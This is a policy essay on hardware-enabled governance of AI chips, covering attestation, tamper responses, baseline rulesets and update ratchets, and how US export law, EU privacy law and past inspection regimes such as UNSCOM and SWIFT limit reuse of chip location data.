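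An owner can prove some things about a chip without the manufacturer's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a rented chip by a physical fingerprint and combines the fingerprint with a timed reply to estimate the chip's location. The method gives weaker guarantees than a secret key and suits cooperative owners, not smugglers.

A feature that owners can choose to use may not stay optional. Nvidia announced its fleet software as an option, then made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds less than a year later. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that when Nvidia made the software compulsory, it also announced that it would apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide.

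Nvidia removed the customer's choice just by changing its terms, but this did not enable the program to change a chip's settings. Customers can read the program's code, but Nvidia's own attestation service checks each chip's integrity, and customers have to accept the result.

### Tamper response without a remote trigger

FlexHEG designers keep the enclosure's self-destruct circuit separate from the updatable processor so that no one can trigger it remotely. Auditors could check images of sample chips for any connection between the two, then break into a few others to confirm that the self-destruct circuit works.

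This avoids the sovereignty concerns that lead Ansari to call remote disablement politically speculative. It also means a treaty body couldn't shut down missing chips unless they needed a licence.

The main drawback of a self-destruct response is that a false alarm could destroy a $30,000 chip. The sensors probably also need a battery to keep working when the chip is unplugged. One alternative is to build a conductive mesh into the case and derive the chip's secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that cutting the mesh would change the key. This needs no battery, but reading the mesh may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that an enclosure with a self-destruct response would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

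Early versions might not keep the two circuits separate. The flexHEG proposal describes a possible stopgap in which simple sensors prompt the system to wipe its start-up code after a break-in. If ordinary firmware did the wiping, whoever signed that firmware could also trigger a wipe remotely.

### Open designs and a narrow range of chips

Publishing a feature's design can expose changes to the feature, though it doesn't prevent them. Firmware is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file. An outsider can compile the code, hash the file and compare the result with the hash in a chip's attestation. If Nvidia had added a hidden function, the hashes would differ.

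Inspecting an open design doesn't reveal changes to the silicon. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or running the checks on an FPGA, a chip that engineers configure after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure might make it easier to inspect. Engineers can also rearrange its circuits without changing what they do, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to plant a back door in the right place. But being able to rearrange the circuits also lets engineers repurpose them.

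Openness conflicts with how companies protect hardware. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. IBM and Private Machines, which made them, published little about how they resist tampering, probably because physical security often depends on secrecy. Petrie's main block design avoids some of this conflict. It stores only public keys, so an attacker has no secret to extract.

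Limiting features to data-centre chips would keep them away from most people. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or less than one in 400,000. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie say enforcement features should go only on specialised AI chips, not on personal communication devices. Researchers could buy phones and laptops and examine them for these features. However, developers who wire gaming chips together would escape the rules, and manufacturers would still be physically able to add the same circuit to future laptops.

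### Permissions that nobody can withdraw

Governments that want updatable rules could still permanently give up control over some computing. They could do this with a baseline ruleset, a set of permissions that a chip falls back on when its licence or current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The simplest version would allow any work on a small cluster, once the chips confirmed how many of them were connected and that their external link was too slow to join a larger cluster.

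Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 64 chips. If the US government sanctions the Johor company and its licences lapse, its 10,000 H100s could keep running as 156 separate clusters. The hospitals renting some of the chips would keep their access, and the sanctioned owner would keep collecting rent. But a single cluster would need about five years at full speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The licence would therefore still help limit large training runs, but it would be almost useless for enforcing sanctions.

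An outsider could check the baseline by letting a sample chip's licence expire and seeing what still runs. Setting the limit is harder. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous baseline leaves little to govern, while a tight one is almost the same as having none. A mistake would also be permanent on the chips of any owner who refused to fix it. If developers learned to train models over slow connections, the Johor company could combine its 156 clusters and pass the EU threshold in about 12 days.

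Authorities could also sign particular workloads as permanently approved, such as running one version of a medical model with its safeguards in place. Hospitals could then use that model on any number of chips, even if the chips' owner lost its licence. Anyone could check the signature. But nobody could withdraw the approval if people later discovered how to misuse the model. A government that could approve its own workloads without other governments' consent could also exempt itself from an international agreement.

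If authorities approved the most common models and simulations, most chips that only run finished models might not need a licence. Developers would apply for a licence when they wanted to train something new. That would greatly reduce the number of owners whom a licence issuer could threaten.

### Rules about future rules

A ruleset could also restrict later rulesets. This is practical when the restriction concerns a number, because a chip or an auditor can easily check whether a new value falls within a set range. For example, governments could agree that a majority may move a training cap between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations, while any other change needs everyone's signature. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures to adjust a parameter within a set range.

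Fairness is much harder to check. Without mentioning China, three governments could approve a rule that slows one type of chip, knowing that mostly Chinese companies use it. Aarne and Petrie doubt that engineers could write a precise restriction against favouring or harming particular states. Even a simple numerical range would have to be permanent, so a range that seemed sensible in 2028 might be wrong by 2032.

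### A ratchet that cannot tighten

Under a ratchet, rules can only become more permissive. The easiest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, because owners will install updates that give them more freedom and ignore the rest. Buyers would then not need to worry that a later update would make their chips report to the US government.

Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100s starts operating in January 2030 under a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per training run. A year later, engineers find that the chips count only one in ten of the operations they perform in one number format. A developer using that format could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in less than four months before the chips stopped the run. Every government in the agreement signs a corrected version.

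If updates are voluntary, anyone exploiting the flaw will keep the old version while careful developers install the correction. If the chip enforces the ratchet, it may reject the correction even from a careful developer, because the correction blocks runs that the old version allowed. No general method can decide whether one program allows everything another does, so engineers could probably enforce a ratchet inside the chip only for simple settings such as the cap.

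| Update that governments sign | Compulsory updates | Voluntary updates | Ratchet enforced by the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap to 10<sup>27</sup> | Every chip gets it | Owners install it | Chip accepts it |
| Correct the counting flaw | Every chip gets it or locks | Only willing owners install it | Chip rejects it if it recognises a tighter rule |
| Lower the cap to 10<sup>25</sup> because of a new danger | Every chip gets it or locks | Only willing owners install it | Chip rejects it |
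| Make chips report to one government | Every chip gets it or locks | Most owners refuse | Chip rejects it if it recognises a tighter rule |

The ratchet blocks the abusive update in the last row for the same reason it blocks the two useful ones above it. Inspectors could still use attestations to identify chips running the flawed version, and governments could pressure their owners. Newer chips could be designed not to share powerful models with older ones. But even if corrected chips went on sale immediately, they would not displace the old ones in frontier development until at least autumn 2033, and perhaps late 2034.

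Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet, which only allows rules to be loosened, could make sense if governments started with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious AI incident. New chips would refuse all large workloads except those known to be safe, and governments would add exceptions as they learned more. Almost all existing chips would still lack the restrictions, so the new ones could start in data centres that run a few approved models. The starting cap could prove too high if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. Governments could instead grant exceptions that expire, which would let them tighten the rules later, but owners would again depend on renewals.

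### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

States could avoid many of these limits by agreeing to use chips only for reporting. In a verification-only agreement, each state uses its chips to prove that it is following the rules, and if it stops, the others respond by means other than the chips. In a ruleset agreement, the chips instead block forbidden work and accept new rules only with enough signatures.

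A feature that only verifies leaves less power to abuse than one that enforces a ruleset, because owners can refuse to report. A ruleset gives its approvers direct control over other people's machines. Requiring several governments to sign it helps prevent abuse only if those governments disagree about how to use that control.

A ruleset holds up better than a verification-only agreement if one state suddenly leaves. Suppose that state has a million H100s. Under a verification-only agreement, it could start a forbidden training run that day and reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 12 days, and its rivals could do the same. Aarne and Petrie call this stock of unrestricted chips a "compute overhang". Under a ruleset, the state's chips would keep blocking the run and would lock when their current rules expired, unless other governments extended the rules. The state would have to manufacture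 unrestricted chips, which would give its rivals time to respond. Governments could lengthen that delay by spreading the supply chain so that no single bloc could make the chips alone.

This advantage disappears if the state has secretly found a way around the rules, which is partly why Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable overall.

The danger of a sudden collapse might also discourage a state from leaving a verification-only agreement. In the model described earlier, if catastrophe is as bad as losing, a state gains by leaving only if its chance of winning is above 74%. That threshold would rise to 83% if the overhang doubled the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Relying on this deterrent would be risky, since the same overhang makes a miscalculation more dangerous.

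Two states could reduce the overhang by locking their own chips to agreed rules in stages. If each had a million chips and they took turns locking 100,000, neither would ever be more than 100,000 chips ahead of the other. Alternatively, the chips could block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, with verification for everything else. That would concentrate the potential for abuse in a short list of rules, which outsiders could examine more easily than a general ruleset.

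### Which limits survive a change of government

A new administration can withdraw a promise and write new contract terms, but it can't remotely add a circuit to a chip that is already overseas. The table shows who could undo each limit on chips already sold.

| Limit | Who could undo it | What a treaty would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed logic | Nobody | New questions and new keyholders |
| Built-in expiry | Nobody, if the circuit sets the date | Control over old chips |
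| Coarse answers | Whoever signs the firmware, unless the silicon sets the limit | Counts of chips at a site |
| Checks the owner starts | The vendor by contract, or a government by law | Evidence from unwilling owners |
| No remote tamper trigger | Nobody, if the circuit is separate | Remote shutdown of missing chips |
| Open design | The vendor, by keeping the next version secret | Checks that depend on secrecy |
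| Data-centre chips only | A vendor, for other devices that it can update | Control of clusters built from gaming chips |
| Baseline ruleset | Nobody, if no update can change it | Later limits on small clusters |
| Ratchet | Nobody without the owner's cooperation | Stricter rules |

Even limits that nobody can undo apply only to the circuit that contains them, so Nvidia could still restrict the chip through the rest of its firmware. If engineers locked that firmware too, Nvidia could no longer fix ordinary bugs.

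Physical limits also last only as long as the chips that contain them. A government that disliked the limits could require a different design for the next generation, which would replace the old chips in frontier development in roughly three to four years, or about one US presidential term.

Requiring another party's consent can restrain a government that wants to use a feature for more than its makers intended. If chips in Malaysia accepted firmware updates only when both Nvidia and the Malaysian government had signed them, Washington could not add a kill switch through Nvidia alone. The chips' root of trust would have to enforce this rule at power-up, and Malaysia would have to understand what it was signing. A later US administration could still insist that new chips drop the second signature, but Malaysian buyers could find that out before they paid for them.

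## Legal and treaty limits on reusing data and powers

Requiring a second signature could stop the US government from changing the firmware in a Malaysian chip, but not from finding new uses for location records the chip has already produced. Once the Commerce Department has a copy of those records, only the law limits where it can send them.

### Who could see chip records under US law

American export law gives business records strong protection from public disclosure but does little to protect them from the rest of the government. The main protection is a confidentiality clause in the enforcement section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers information the government obtains through licence applications, reporting duties, record-keeping rules and investigations under the Act. Officials must withhold this information from the public, even in response to a freedom-of-information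 request, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

The July 2025 U.S. House draft of the Chip Security Act set no rules about who could see Commerce's chip registry. Huizenga's June 2026 draft adds such rules by applying the export-control confidentiality clause to the whole chip security section. It would also let Commerce demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or physically guarding the chips, not only from licence holders.

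Suppose the final law keeps that wording, and Commerce's registry shows that a cloud company has 24,000 H100s near Ipoh.

| Who wants the record | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| An agency that enforces export law | Officials must pass the record on if it is relevant to enforcement, unless this would expose sources or methods |
| Any other federal agency | Commerce may share it, case by case |
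| A congressional committee with jurisdiction | Commerce must hand it over if the chair or the senior minority member asks |
| The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress | It can obtain the record under its own statute, and may pass confidential details only to Congress |
| The public | Nothing, unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest |
| Malaysia's government, or a treaty body | The clause makes no provision for them |

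Intelligence agencies could also receive the record, because an executive order makes the government's export enforcement centre a "conduit" between law enforcement and the intelligence community for information about potential violations.

The second row is the loosest because the U.S. Code gives no test for when Commerce should share a record with an agency that doesn't enforce export law, and no limit on what that agency does with it. A trade official could use information about the Ipoh site in tariff talks with Malaysia without breaking the clause. Commerce's rule on export filings is similarly loose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* lets officials use the data "solely for official purposes", which include statistics at the Census Bureau and export control at the State Department and two border agencies.

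Limiting chip records to "the purposes of the Act" wouldn't help much either, because those purposes include furthering American foreign policy.

Under the separate Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who leaks trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year. But the Act punishes only disclosures that no other law authorises, and the export statute authorises most sharing inside the government. The confidentiality clause also does not bind Nvidia, whose use of its own copy of the location data depends on its contracts with customers.

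An owner who objected to a new use would also struggle to challenge it in court. Export control is exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to sue federal agencies over unlawful decisions. Huizenga's draft would extend the exemption to chip security. Foreign companies operating abroad generally can't invoke the US Constitution either.

Congress has written much tighter rules for census and tax data. Census law allows officials to use people's answers only for statistics, and tax law lists who may receive a tax return. The export clause leaves both sets of rules intact. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and that November a federal judge halted the sharing. The plaintiffs sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the owner of the Ipoh chips could not have brought the same case.

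Congress can change even a strict statute. In 1942 it lifted the confidentiality of census records for the war effort. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found in 2007 that the Census Bureau had then given the Secret Service names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

### Why European privacy law protects people and not machines

The best-known purpose limitation rule is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new use is compatible, it must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. If the new use is incompatible,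 the organisation needs the person's consent or a law that permits it. Fines for breaking the rule can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Most chip records would fall outside the GDPR, which covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. When an H100 in Frankfurt answers a ping, the reply identifies a chip that belongs to a company, and companies have no rights under the GDPR, which grew out of laws meant to protect private life. A workload log with an engineer's username in it would be personal data. The serial number of a chip that one researcher rents alone could possibly be personal data too, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that even an internet address can be personal data if whoever has recorded it has a realistic legal way to find out whose it is.

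The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closer. It covers data that connected products generate, whether or not the data concern a person. A manufacturer may use the non-personal data only under a contract with the user, and may not use it to learn about the user's finances, assets or production methods in ways that would undermine the user's market position. This is close to the case of the Nvidia salesperson who notices a customer's chips going idle. But the Act excludes products whose main function is to process data on behalf of someone other than the user, so a cloud company that rents out its chips may get no protection.

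Neither law would do much to stop a European government from obtaining chip data for national security, which is mostly a matter for member states. But local law could influence the American system. Under Huizenga's draft, Commerce would have to explain how its rules apply in countries with data-privacy or data-localisation laws, and be flexible where those laws require it. If Malaysia required chip location records to stay in the country, Commerce would have to find some way to work with that.

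### What inspection treaties promise

Weapons treaties deal with machines and factories, so their confidentiality rules fit chips better. The IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement for states that have renounced nuclear weapons limits inspections to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody has diverted nuclear material to explosives. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and may not share what it learns with other states, except what its governing board needs to do its job. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must study the drawings on the state's premises and may not take a copy. A Chinese data centre could show inspectors a workload log on the same terms.

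The agreement also separates inspection from enforcement. IAEA inspectors can't shut a reactor down. If they can't rule out diversion, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. A chip treaty that copied this would not let its inspectors withhold operating licences.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. A state can mark the information it hands over as confidential, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can then release it only with that state's consent or under procedures tied strictly to the needs of the convention. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If an inspector commits a serious breach, the OPCW's director can waive their immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

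The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. American law partly makes up for this by letting a company sue the US government for harm that inspectors cause. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section also exempts companies' confidential chemical data from freedom-of-information releases, but explicitly allows officials to give the data to the OPCW's secretariat. Export law has no such exception for a chip treaty body, and Congress would need to write one before Commerce could comfortably share its registry. BIS does have relevant experience, because it already protects chemical companies' confidential information for the convention under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information*.

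A member state that receives confidential information from the OPCW must also treat it "exclusively in connection with its rights and obligations under this Convention". A similar rule in a chip treaty would conflict with American export law. If treaty inspectors found 5,000 smuggled H100s in a declared Chinese data centre and reported the serial numbers to the US government, the treaty would allow American officials to use the numbers only to check China's compliance. But the export statute requires an official who obtains information relevant to enforcement to give it to the enforcement agencies, which could then prosecute, for example, a Malaysian reseller that had supplied the chips.

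China would have a strong reason to hide smuggled chips if declaring them exposed its suppliers, but Washington would be reluctant to give up that evidence. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is roughly right, hiding them would seriously weaken the treaty. I expect Congress would have to choose between punishing old smuggling and learning where the chips went.

### Reuse that members agreed to

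The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it in Vienna already runs most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network can also detect earthquakes that cause tsunamis.

After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 220,000 people, the organisation's member states agreed to share its data with warning centres on a trial basis. They made the arrangement permanent in 2006. Only warning centres that UNESCO recognises qualify, and each signs its own arrangement with the organisation. Centres in more than a dozen countries, including Malaysia, now use the data.

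Reuse was easy here partly because it harmed nobody. A state whose station detects an undersea earthquake gives away no secret, and the members were already receiving the data. The treaty's drafters had also allowed for reuse by stating that the treaty does not restrict the exchange of data for scientific purposes. A chip registry could support a few harmless uses of this kind, such as giving electricity planners national totals. Telling sanctions officials which company owns which chips is different, because that use harms the person who supplied the data.

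### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Charter already barred UN staff from taking instructions from any government. But UNSCOM had little money and no intelligence service, so governments lent it experts and equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane.

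Iraqi security units moved documents and equipment before inspectors arrived, and from 1996 some UNSCOM teams recorded the units' radio traffic. The recording was arguably still part of UNSCOM's job, since the units were hiding what it was looking for. But UNSCOM couldn't decode the recordings alone, so it sought help from friendly governments, including the United States, Britain and Israel. Those governments could then study the recordings for their own purposes. Scott Ritter, the inspector who ran much of the effort, later complained that Washington had taken it over and shared little of what it learned.

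In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the radio relays that carried pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras to Baghdad, and had used it to monitor Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. American officials said that their intelligence work had supported the inspections, and denied using UNSCOM to undermine Iraq's government.

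By then UNSCOM had left Iraq, just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and inspectors stayed out for almost four years. Iraq had obstructed them long before the spying became public, so the scandal can't fully explain their absence, but it gave Baghdad an argument that was hard to answer. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them inspection findings in return.

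For chips, the equipment worries me most. The cameras had a legitimate purpose that Iraq knew about, and the relays were an ordinary upgrade. A gateway or power meter in a Chinese data centre would also need upgrades, and the country with the best engineers would probably offer to do them.

### American access to payment records

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between thousands of banks. In 2001 it kept copies of its messages for 124 days at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. After the September 11 attacks, OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, subpoenaed large batches of messages from the Virginia centre and searched them for terrorist financing. The New York Times exposed the programme in June 2006.

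Europe already had a purpose limitation rule, in a 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced. In November 2006 the EU's data protection regulators concluded that SWIFT and the banks using it had broken European law, though Belgium's own regulator cleared SWIFT two years later. The rule did not keep SWIFT's data from the US Treasury, because SWIFT had a computer centre in Virginia and had to obey American subpoenas.

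SWIFT changed the balance by changing where it kept data. At the end of 2009 it stopped copying messages between European banks to Virginia. The Treasury now needed Europe's agreement, and in February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an interim deal by 378 votes to 196. The revised agreement, which took effect that August, has most of the clauses a chip regime would want:

- The Treasury may use the data only against terrorism and its financing, and may not mine them for patterns.
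- Each search needs prior evidence linking its subject to terrorism.
- Independent overseers, including one whom the European Commission appoints, can block a search.
- The Treasury must delete unused messages after five years.
- Sharing information about an EU citizen or resident with a third country generally needs the consent of that person's home state.

The checks worked unevenly. Europol, the EU's police agency, has to confirm that each American request is narrow enough, but it also receives leads from the programme, so it has a reason to approve requests. In 2011 its supervisory body found that the written requests were too vague to assess and that American officials had supplied some of the details orally. In 2013, documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been tapping SWIFT's network directly. The European Parliament called for the agreement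 to be suspended, but the Commission found no evidence of a breach and kept it in force. The NSA could have tapped the network without breaching the agreement, which limits what the Treasury does with data it receives but cannot stop another agency from taking data by a different route.

### Clauses for a chip regime

The table sets out possible wording for location data and how far each clause could have helped in the two cases.

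| Clause | Possible wording for chips | Iraq | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Officials may use location data only to decide whether a chip is in a destination of concern | Little, since UNSCOM's mandate already covered only weapons | Little, since a subpoena overrode European limits |
| Bar on sharing | Recipients may not pass records to other agencies or governments | Could have covered the recordings UNSCOM handed over, but not what a government collected itself | Could have kept leads inside the Treasury, but not stopped the first transfer |
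| Audit | Outside technicians may open any device and read every access log | Might have found the hidden equipment | Could have alerted European regulators before 2006 |
| Penalties | Prosecution for officials, and compensation for owners | Little, since the agents answered to their own government | Little, since SWIFT risked penalties whichever law it obeyed |
| Sunset | The power ends after three years unless legislators renew it | Little, since the listening was secret | Would have forced a fresh decision on an emergency programme |
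| Deletion | Officials delete ping replies after 30 days | Little, since the US held its own copies | Would have limited how far back the Treasury could search |
| Consent to new uses | The host government must approve each new use | UNSCOM could have refused, if anyone had asked | Won Europe better terms in 2010 |

The permitted use has to be narrow. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, according to Faisal, Senator Elizabeth Warren said any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A clause that limited Commerce to identifying the country would stop officials from counting the chips near Ipoh. Huizenga's draft gives Commerce 270 days to propose its first rules and requires it to ask the public how companies should share information securely, so Commerce could write the clause itself. A later Secretary could then drop the clause without the public notice and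 comment that most agencies must provide, so I'd want it in the statute.

It should also come before any wider collection. Huizenga's draft directs Commerce to prioritise reducing confidentiality risks only when it develops the later, enhanced mechanisms. CSIS notes that the 2025 draft put off telemetry and throttling until after a feasibility study. By the time telemetry was added, companies would already have built their reporting systems.

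A permitted-use clause for operating licences would list the reasons for refusing a renewal, such as diversion or tampering. But sanctions law would still stop an American issuer from renewing a sanctioned company's licences. To prevent this, Congress would have to exempt renewals from sanctions, as it exempted books and films in 1988.

A strict deletion rule would make it harder to verify a treaty later, because it would also erase the registry's history of each chip. Deleting ping replies but keeping records of sales and resales would preserve most of what a treaty body needs. Or Commerce could encrypt the older records and split the key between itself and the host country, so that opening them required both governments. Neither measure would remove weekly totals that a recipient had already written down as the Ipoh chips came online.

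A sunset clause's renewal terms matter as much as its length. The SWIFT agreement ran for five years and then renewed automatically each year unless either side objected, so nobody has had to vote for it again. If a chip power expired unless Congress and the host country both renewed it, its supporters would have to justify it again each time.

Clauses requiring consent for reuse have the best record, but they have worked only for parties that could withhold the data. Europe got its terms after SWIFT had stopped storing European payment messages in Virginia. Members of the test-ban organisation run the monitoring stations on their own territory. Malaysia would be in a similar position if its own agency ran the trusted server, kept the ping replies and sent the US Commerce Department only a weekly list of chips that had failed the location check. Commerce would have to ask Malaysia for anything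 more, though it could still restrict future chip sales if it didn't like the answer.
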